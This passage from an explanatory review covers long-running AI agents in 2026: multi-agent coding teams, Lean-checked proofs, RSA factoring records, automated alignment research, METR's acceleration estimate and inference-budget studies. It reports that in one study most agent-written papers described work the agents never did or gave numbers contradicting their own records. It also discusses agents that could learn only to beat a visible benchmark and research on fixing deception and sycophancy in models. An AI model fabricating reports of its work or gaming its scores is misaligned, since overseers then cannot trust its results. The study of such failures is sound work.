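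*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) offers one explanation, arguing that when an agent passes on its findings in a message, information can be lost but never added. In its experiments, which tested the ability to combine several facts, not to code, single agents matched or beat teams that used the same number of reasoning tokens.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 on eight web applications and found that token use per agent was lowest with around eight agents. But total token use rose with every increase in team size, and this part of the study did not measure the quality of the applications. Results like these therefore do not show which team size is best.

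### The largest teams

Cursor's 2,000 agents are among the largest coding teams documented by late 2026. Lin had divided the browser into several areas, each with its own instructions, planners and machine. Each machine ran about 300 agents, which implies roughly seven teams sharing a codebase. Lyu and colleagues also cite Agensh, a system without a central coordinator that its developers report scaling to 1,024 agents.

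A smaller team has done one of the largest jobs on software that people use. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, 64 instances of an early version of Claude Fable 5 did most of the translation of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. They wrote more than a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000, or at most about 17 cents a line. Like the compiler team, which had GCC, they had a working program to compare theirs with.

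## What have long agent runs achieved in mathematics and research?

Agents have done much better on work that a computer can check than on work that it can't. The agents that wrote the C compiler could compare their work with GCC. A new theorem has no existing version to compare with, but a computer can still check its proof step by step, and in the autumn of 2026 AI systems proved several famous conjectures. Other research is harder to check. Some produces a score that an agent can try to raise, and some depends on an expert's opinion of whether an idea is good.

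### How an agent searches for a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. An agent can use it in roughly the way that a coding agent uses a test suite:

1. The agent writes the theorem in Lean, or receives it from a person.
2. It breaks the theorem into smaller statements, called lemmas. It can leave these unproved for the moment while Lean checks that the theorem would follow from them.
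3. It writes a proof of one lemma and runs Lean, which either accepts the proof or reports where it fails and what remains to be shown.
4. It repairs the proof, splits the lemma further, or abandons the plan and tries another.

A proof that Lean accepts covers every case, whereas a program can pass all its tests and still fail on an input that nobody tried. However, somebody has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about, because an agent could prove a slightly weaker one by mistake.

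Agents can also find a proof first and write it in Lean afterward. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October 2026 and had a Lean version the next day. The conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. It implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle around, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

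### Three days on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

The run with the clearest public timeline produced a proof of a conjecture about quantum computers. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how the start-up's research system found the proof using several instances of an Anthropic model that is not public.

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know how much faster a quantum computer can answer a yes-or-no question about a random string of bits than an ordinary computer can. They measured speed by how many times the computer reads its input. After *T* reads, the probability that a quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in the bits of degree at most 2*T*. If an ordinary computer can estimate this polynomial by reading only a few bits, it can imitate the quantum computer with those few reads.

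The conjecture is that some bit always matters a lot. A bit's influence is the change in the polynomial when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI gives the example

*f*(*x*) = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃.

Flipping *x*₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of *x*₃ is only 0.01. Flipping *x*₁ changes the value by 0.2 when *x*₂ is 1 and has no effect otherwise, so its influence is 0.02. A computer that reads only *x*₄ can therefore estimate the answer fairly well.

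The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture says that if a polynomial in any number of bits has values between 0 and 1, degree *d* and variance *v*, at least one bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*. An ordinary computer can then keep reading the most influential bit until little uncertainty remains. The result rules out exponential quantum speed-ups for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs. It does not affect speed-ups that rely on a pattern in the input, such as Shor's algorithm for factoring. Aaronson (2026) says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that most researchers had not expected the excluded speed-ups to exist.

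PSI's system completed a proof on the third day of the run, and Lean accepted it. PSI then gave the system related problems, and it improved the result twice while working on them. Lean's check matters because an earlier attempt to solve the conjecture, which Aaronson wrote about in 2019, turned out to contain an error.

People contributed the conjecture, the argument linking it to quantum computers, and the earlier results that the proof builds on, including work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. PSI's staff built the system. Four researchers at Stanford, who had proved a special case in August, have since read the proof and are writing a shorter explanation for experts. PSI doesn't say how much compute the system used, so the three days could represent work by a few model instances or by thousands.

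### More proofs than people can read

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that some had Lean certificates, but that hardly any human had understood any of the proofs yet.

One of these papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof does have a Lean certificate, but Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years working towards a proof, found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and Moshkovitz had to ask OpenAI's Astra model to piece together a central claim from passages scattered across the paper. Lean can therefore confirm that a theorem is true long before mathematicians understand why, and much of the human work now comes after the proof.

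Anthropic and OpenAI also separately produced proofs of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Both released their proofs on 23 November, Anthropic first. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from an *n* × *n* table of numbers by a formula much like the one for the determinant. Small circuits of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant, but Valiant conjectured that none can compute the permanent.

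Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows such a circuit must have size at least about exp(log^(4/3) *n*), and OpenAI's gives exp(log^(5/4) *n*), ignoring constants in the exponents. Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial, because *n^k* equals exp(*k* log *n*), where log *n* is raised only to the first power. Both are still far below the size of the best known circuits, which is about 2^*n*. Two proofs with different bounds on the same day suggest that this level of ability does not depend on one company's system.

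### Breaking factoring records

A factorization is even easier to check than a proof, because anyone can multiply the factors together. RSA challenge numbers are products of two large primes, published to test how secure RSA encryption is. The record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when people working with coding agents broke it twice in 16 days, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

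Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the company's agent Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude. Both agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, and the computations ran on machines that would otherwise have been idle.

The agents used an old factoring method and did the engineering to make it run well on modern hardware, which is close to ordinary coding-agent work. The records also depended on access to data-centre GPUs, because the computation needed a lot of hardware. Weis warned that many organisations with such GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys.

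### Improving a measured result

Much AI research consists of changing how a model is trained and measuring whether the model improves. An agent can do this in a loop, using experiments to evaluate each change as it would use a test suite to check code. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

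Anthropic has also tried agents as alignment researchers, who look for ways to make models behave as intended. In an early study, nine agents searched for a way to train a model without giving it correct answers. After 800 hours in total, or about 89 hours per agent, their best method had closed 97% of the performance gap to a model trained on the correct answers. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

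A larger study followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic asked agents to fix ten known failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, the agents proposed a training method, tested it on a benchmark and used the result to choose what to try next. A method counted as a fix only if it did not make the model less capable in general.

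The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures. An agent that can see its score might learn only to beat the benchmark, so the team also tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not seen, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements persisted in each case.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each on the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents'. On deception, the agents closed 85% of what Anthropic calls the safety gap, while the researchers closed 20%. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas did not help. Eight hours is short for a research project, so the study doesn't show that agents would beat people who had weeks. Someone had also already identified each failure and built a benchmark for it, which is often the harder part of alignment research.

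*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tries to separate the choice of experiments from the ability to code. The tested model decides which experiments to run and draws conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent carries them out. The benchmark has eight open-ended problems from AI research, with a limit of 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU or 120 hours in total. It compares each model with the best human expert attempt at each problem.

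The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts with 2.3 times less experimental compute (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be small), at about a thirtieth of their average cost per run. The compute advantage of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores have kept doubling every 14.6 months.

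### When success is hard to define

In TasteVal, the agent receives a problem that people have already judged worth solving. Epoch AI's InnovationEval is more demanding and tests whether agents can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the first version, the technique to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents could find any method that gave a similar improvement.

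The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement from the human method, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. This is only one technique, and the comparison is demanding because researchers usually try many ideas that fail before they find a method worth publishing. A typical researcher with the same budget might not have matched it either. But the result suggests that the success of Anthropic's alignment agents depended partly on having a well-defined failure to fix.

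Owen and Bye's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", and false claims were also the main problem in a test outside AI research. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to scientific papers in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied 15 unpublished research directions and listed the conditions that a good follow-up had to meet. None of the 135 resulting papers met them all, and 114 (84%) failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. A proof checker would have rejected the equivalent mistakes in mathematics at once, but here a scientist had to find them in papers that looked finished.

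METR included work of this kind in its November 2026 update on time horizons. Newsroom America, drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, describes one new task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers found none of them useful, though this account is second-hand and may be blunter than METR's own wording. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

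Designing a good evaluation requires predicting what future models will find difficult and how they might cheat, and no program can check those predictions. This also makes these skills hard to train, because reinforcement learning needs a score. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same article, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and thinks much more work is needed to understand how they perform on such tasks.

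### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude do?

AI companies use their own agents for all these kinds of work, so their overall progress is another way to measure what the agents contribute. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures.

| Period in 2026 | Anthropic's figure | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | 8 times as much code per engineer as before 2025 | Anthropic, *When AI builds itself* |
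| June (announced) | Claude writes over 80% of merged code | Tom's Hardware |
| August | Claude leads 26% of research and development work, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic, a September post on the pace of AI development |
| September | Claude writes over 90% of code | Infobae, on Anthropic's securities filing |
| Third quarter | Over 45 times as much code per engineer as in 2024 | Infobae, on Anthropic's securities filing |

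The company produced all of these figures itself. The 26% comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and "leads" still means working under human supervision.

Lines of code are a poor measure of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The later jump to 45 reinforces this, since it is hard to believe that Anthropic's engineers became several times more productive within a quarter. Thomas Kwa of METR still considers the code figures informative. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to the eightfold increase, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

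### METR's assessment

METR staff then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment apart from free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

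Most of the staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The table shows how the estimate varies.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
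| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Values that would not surprise METR | close to 1.3 or 3 times |

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

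Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic says it removed confidential information that could help its competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

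In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

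### What would a doubling imply?

If progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is a METR employee but did not work on the assessment.

A model's capability depends on training compute and on how efficiently the software uses it. Suppose compute contributes *c* to the yearly rate of progress and software contributes *s*. To double the total without speeding up *c*, software progress has to rise from *s* to *c* + 2*s*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times as fast. If *c* is between half of *s* and equal to it, this gives Cotra's figure of 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

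Software progress needs both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of progress grows with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra roughly estimates that it takes ten times as much, because new ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

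The agreement between these two figures only weakly supports either. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Cotra's result also depends heavily on the starting point. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers in place of the doubling, the same steps give software progress 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast and a labour increase of only 2.6 to 3.2 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

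In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold acceleration of labour very unlikely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely, finds METR's result unsurprising but accepts that the public models alone would fit a single jump with Claude Mythos. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on including Anthropic's unreleased models.

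dprkay (2026) replotted the published data in *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, fits the data quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

A more serious challenge is that coding agents may not have caused Anthropic's speedup. nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in pace in 2024. OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning, and coding agents were not yet good enough to be the reason. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, so the company may have gone through the same one-time change a year later. This could also help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, since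 OpenAI's faster pace already covers much of the earlier period.

METR partly agrees, as it attributes some of the late-2025 acceleration to causes other than AI. It disagrees about why progress has stayed fast since then, and Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress, and prefers the data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. Naam's comparison implies that the internal tasks those companies' models complete 80% of the time would take a person only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Agents could still speed up research a great deal by doing thousands of such tasks, but people would have to choose the tasks and combine the results.

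## What does a larger budget buy for the same model?

Many results so far come from newer models that also had larger budgets, so it is hard to tell how much the budget contributed. Some researchers have therefore kept the model fixed and changed only the inference compute. They can use more compute serially, by letting one run continue for longer, or in parallel, by starting several independent runs of the same task. A longer run can build on its earlier work, but it can also get stuck on a bad idea. Separate runs avoid that, but each starts from nothing, and a person or program has to pick the best result.

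### The AI Security Institute's study

The broadest comparison was published in June 2026 by McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. It covers 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. In the main experiment, they ran three generations of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of GPT (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) on five of the benchmarks. For the other two, which test cybersecurity, they reused earlier results from ten models on one and five on the other.

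In the main experiment, each model ran ten times on every task. In five of the runs, the harness reported whether each answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. In the other five, the harness confirmed only that it had saved the answer. The model could submit up to 999 answers in either case, but the run ended early if another model judged that three in a row were essentially the same. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct.

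The table compares the study's limits with the highest limits that evaluators usually set. McFadyen and colleagues converted some of the usual limits from hours or turns into tokens. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget, because the limits rose by very different factors.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit | Study's limit | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
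|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |
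| Hacking challenges | 71 | – | 50 million | – | – |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | 1 | – | 100 million | – | – |

Raising the token limit on FrontierMath from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points, while raising it on SWE-Bench Pro from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3. The FrontierMath result is imprecise because there were only 12 tasks, so the gain amounts to less than one and a half extra tasks solved, and it varied widely between models. The two oldest models stopped improving early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving.

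McFadyen and colleagues conclude that budgets beyond the usual limits would improve scores little on either software benchmark. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro but doubtful for Terminal-Bench, where the limit rose by only 37%. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and if they continued at the same rate, a tenfold larger budget would add about 9 points. On the hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

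### Why extra tokens did so little on SWE-Bench Pro

On SWE-Bench Pro, the agents rarely used up their existing token budget. Only 0.3% of the runs with feedback and 8% of those without it reached the limit. The rest ended because the agent had solved the task or kept submitting the same answer.

Letting agents submit more than once helped far more. It raised the share of SWE-Bench Pro tasks solved by 14.4 points, from about 53% to 67%. Agents made 90% of that gain by their third or fourth submission and nearly all of it before reaching 16 million tokens, so extending the limit to 30 million added almost nothing. The study's rule against repeated answers may also have ended some runs that would have recovered.

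Repeated submission helped on the other four benchmarks too, by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on Terminal-Bench, 14.2 on HealthBench and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, at 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without, probably because agents can learn much of the same information by running the code. On Terminal-Bench, feedback mainly reduced the number of submissions needed. Agents made 90% of their gain by the fifth submission with feedback but needed up to 14 without it.

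The gains without feedback are partly hypothetical, because a real user would not know which of several answers was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents usually kept a correct solution once they found it.

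### What newer models do with the same budget

A newer model can score higher than an older one at the same budget for several reasons, which McFadyen and colleagues separated into three measures:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs. Requiring two successes excludes most lucky guesses.
- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve a task within its reach.
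- **Reliability** is the share of runs that succeed on those tasks.

Suppose an older model can solve 50 of 100 tasks and succeeds in 60% of its runs on those tasks. It then succeeds in 30% of all runs. If its successor can solve 60 tasks and succeeds in 80% of its runs on them, it succeeds in 48% of all runs, even if it uses as many tokens per solution as the older model.

Most of the progress between generations was of this kind. Reach improved on all six benchmarks in the analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it has only one task. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four, but not clearly on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens, and this could hide efficiency gains. But the general pattern was the same when McFadyen and colleagues looked only at tasks that every model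 could solve.

A small token budget can make a new model look closer in ability to its predecessor than it is, because the new model can complete some tasks only if it gets enough tokens.

### How much can repeated attempts add?

Parallel runs are usually measured by pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

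pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If an agent has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

In practice the gain is usually much smaller, because a 20% success rate across a benchmark does not mean a 20% chance on every task. Every attempt uses the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge, so the agent fails some tasks every time. Suppose the agent has a 40% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. It still solves 20% of the tasks on its first attempt, but ten attempts solve only 50% of them, and a thousand attempts would do no better.

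In *FC-SWE* (2026), a software engineering agent solved 41.7% of its tasks on the first attempt, 52.8% within two attempts and 70.7% within 11. If each attempt had been independent and had a 41.7% chance of success on every task, two attempts would have solved 66% of the tasks and 11 would have solved nearly all of them. The agent fell far short of that, even though it had information about why its earlier attempts had failed. The second attempt added 11 percentage points, and the next nine added an average of 2 each.

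### One long run or several short ones?

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten short ones that split the same total number of tokens. A task counted as solved if any of the ten runs solved it. For HealthBench, which gives partial credit, they counted any answer above the median score as a success.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
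|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

Splitting the budget helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where the model only has to answer a question and an attempt can be short. On the other three benchmarks, the agent writes and runs code, and each attempt needs many more tokens to make progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs did better than one only when each had at least 2.3 million tokens.

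Newer models gained less from splitting the budget into short runs. On FrontierMath, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The figures for ten runs hold only if someone can recognise the correct answer among the ten, which is hard for medical advice.

More recent results on longer tasks mostly favour a single run. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, has 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics and other fields that can each occupy an agent for at least 12 hours. On 17 of them, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, while the best of six separate two-hour runs scored 36.1 on average. The difference can't be due only to more chances to get lucky, because the six short runs had the same total time.

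*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on making AI software run more efficiently. It compared a single run of 12 or 24 hours with two or four shorter runs that used the same total GPU-hours. The best of four short runs achieved 103% of the long run's performance when the agent was optimising one computation, 97% for a component, and 77% for a whole training or serving system. There were only two tasks of each type, so the first two figures are too close to 100% to favour either approach. Astra did better with one long run on all six tasks, while Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on three.

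*SEAR* (2026), which had agents write programs to control robots, suggests that a single long session has a large advantage over short attempts when those attempts would end before the model's first success. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model that typically succeeded within a short attempt, gained 2.9 points from a long session, while the other four models gained 14.5 to 31.9. This would also explain why splitting the budget worked for exam questions but not for optimising a whole system.

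Short runs do have an advantage when an agent has misunderstood the problem. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) observes that agents fixing bugs open more files if their search finds nothing useful, but rarely give up a wrong first theory of the bug's cause. A new run may start with a better theory.

Parallel agents can also save time without improving the result. In *Stateless Language Agents*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave between one and 15 agents a total of 1 billion tokens to speed up a small program for a simulated processor. A coordinating agent assigned each of them different experiments. A single agent took 98 hours and got the program down to 1,109 processor cycles, while 15 agents took 15 hours and got it down to 1,107. After a quarter of the budget, however, the 15 agents had only reached 1,325 cycles, compared with 1,151 for the single agent, so with a smaller budget, running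 15 agents would have saved time but produced a slower program.

### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

Repeated attempts help only if a verifier can identify a correct one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that if the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, repeated attempts can't raise accuracy above a certain limit, however large the budget.

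Suppose 20% of an agent's attempts are right. The tests accept all of these, but also accept 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the tests accept 20 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so 20/28, or 71%, of the accepted answers are right. In general, if *p* is the share of attempts that are right and *f* the share of wrong ones that the verifier accepts, the share of accepted answers that are right is

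*p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The formula does not include the number of attempts. More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts at least one answer, but they don't make the accepted answer more trustworthy. The table shows what happens if the agent stops at the first answer that passes the tests.

| Maximum attempts | Accepts a right answer | Accepts a wrong answer | Accepts nothing |
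|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| 3 | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| 10 | 69% | 28% | 4% |
| No limit | 71% | 29% | 0% |

Ten attempts give a right answer 69% of the time, compared with 89% if the verifier were perfect. The chance of accepting a wrong answer also more than triples between one attempt and ten. If a wrong answer does more than two and a half times as much harm as a right one does good, using this agent is worse than doing nothing, however many attempts it makes.

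The problem is worse on hard tasks. If 2% of attempts are right and the verifier is equally strict, only 17% of accepted answers are right. An agent that has already failed many times is probably facing a hard task, so an answer that passes on the fiftieth attempt deserves more suspicion than one that passes on the first.

Stroebl and colleagues tested this on short programming exercises. They sampled at least 200 solutions per exercise from each of several models, used the exercises' ordinary tests as the verifier, and checked the accepted solutions with a much larger set of tests. Weaker models more often wrote wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests, so many of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. These models are now old and the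 exercises were simple, but the same reasoning applies to any model whose verifier accepts some wrong answers. A proof checker such as Lean does not accept false proofs, which is one reason large budgets have worked so well in mathematics.

Current open models also have difficulty choosing between finished attempts. *Before the Rollout Ends* had two models each make eight attempts at every SWE-bench Verified task, then used another model to pick one. The best existing method closed only 27% and 35% of the gap, for the two models, between picking at random and always picking a correct attempt if there was one. A new method closed 51% and 49%. It judged each attempt from its first 60 steps, so the harness did not have to run all eight to the end. About half of the possible benefit of making eight attempts was still lost because the harness picked the wrong one.

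### How scores rise during a long run

*EdgeBench* has some of the most detailed measurements of how an agent's score rises with time. The table shows the average best score so far, out of 100, for two models on all 134 tasks.

| Time | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 39.0 | 36.8 |
| 4 hours | 45.7 | 42.1 |
| 8 hours | 49.8 | 46.3 |
| 12 hours | 51.3 | 48.4 |

Opus gained 6.7 points between the second and fourth hours, but only 5.6 in the eight hours after that. The ByteDance team found that such averages closely follow the curve

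*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘᵢ𝒹/*t*)^β),

where *S*ₘₐₓ is the score that the curve approaches, *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the time at which the agent reaches half of it, and β controls how sharply the score rises. With a ceiling of 60, a midpoint of one hour and β = 1, the score would be 40 after two hours, 48 after four, 53 after eight and 56 after 16. Each doubling of the time adds less than the one before.

The team proposes that solving one part of a task helps an agent solve others, until few parts remain. This would make progress slow at the start, fast in the middle and slow at the end. The curve's good fit is only weak evidence for this theory, because other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. The curve still seems useful for forecasting. When the team fitted it to the first six and a half hours, it predicted the average scores for the rest of the 12 hours to within about a point. It also fit runs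 of up to 72 hours on a smaller set of tasks.

Individual runs are much less regular. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 versions over 12 hours, and only 27 noticeably improved its best score. Those 27 raised the score from 42.8 to 67.0.

Hu and colleagues also found that long periods without progress can end suddenly. In 51 of their 150 runs, the agent set a new best score after going at least a quarter of the time limit without one. In the second half of their time, 135 runs improved. The median improvement was only about 3%, but 33 runs improved by more than 10%. Someone who relies on a short test can therefore choose the wrong model. GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 after a quarter of the time, but Opus was ahead from the halfway point on.

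### Agents that stop too early

The benchmarks by ByteDance and by Hu and colleagues did not let agents stop early. When agents can choose when to stop, they often leave much of their budget unused. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours. The agent itself ended 66% of the runs, typically after about a third of the allowed time. On FrontierSWE, a set of software projects with a 20-hour limit, 77% of runs ended early.

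Runs that end early make the returns to a larger budget look smaller than they are. Zheng and colleagues calculate that 28% of the slowdown in AutoLab's average scores came from runs ending, and the rest from slower progress in the runs that continued. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically stopped after a fifth of the allotted time. Of seven models, GPT-5.5 ranked last and Gemini 3.1 Pro second to last by gains over the whole time limit, but they ranked second and first, respectively, by gains per hour worked.

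The agents tended to stop just after submitting something, whether or not it had improved their score. When other runs by the same model on the same task had a similar score at that point but kept going, they gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. Starting a new run whenever the agent quit, and keeping the best result, added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. Zheng and colleagues calculated the figures for restarts by recombining recorded runs. If the harness kept the last result instead of the best, restarting made the final score about 8 points lower than that of a single run.

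A higher limit also does little if the agent puts too little effort into each step. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), in which agents design electronic circuits, tested one model at five effort settings. Raising the time limit from two to six hours added 10 points at the highest setting, 6 at the next and nothing at the three lowest. At the lowest setting, every run that failed had made its last change to the circuit within the first hour.

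### Agents that keep going without progress

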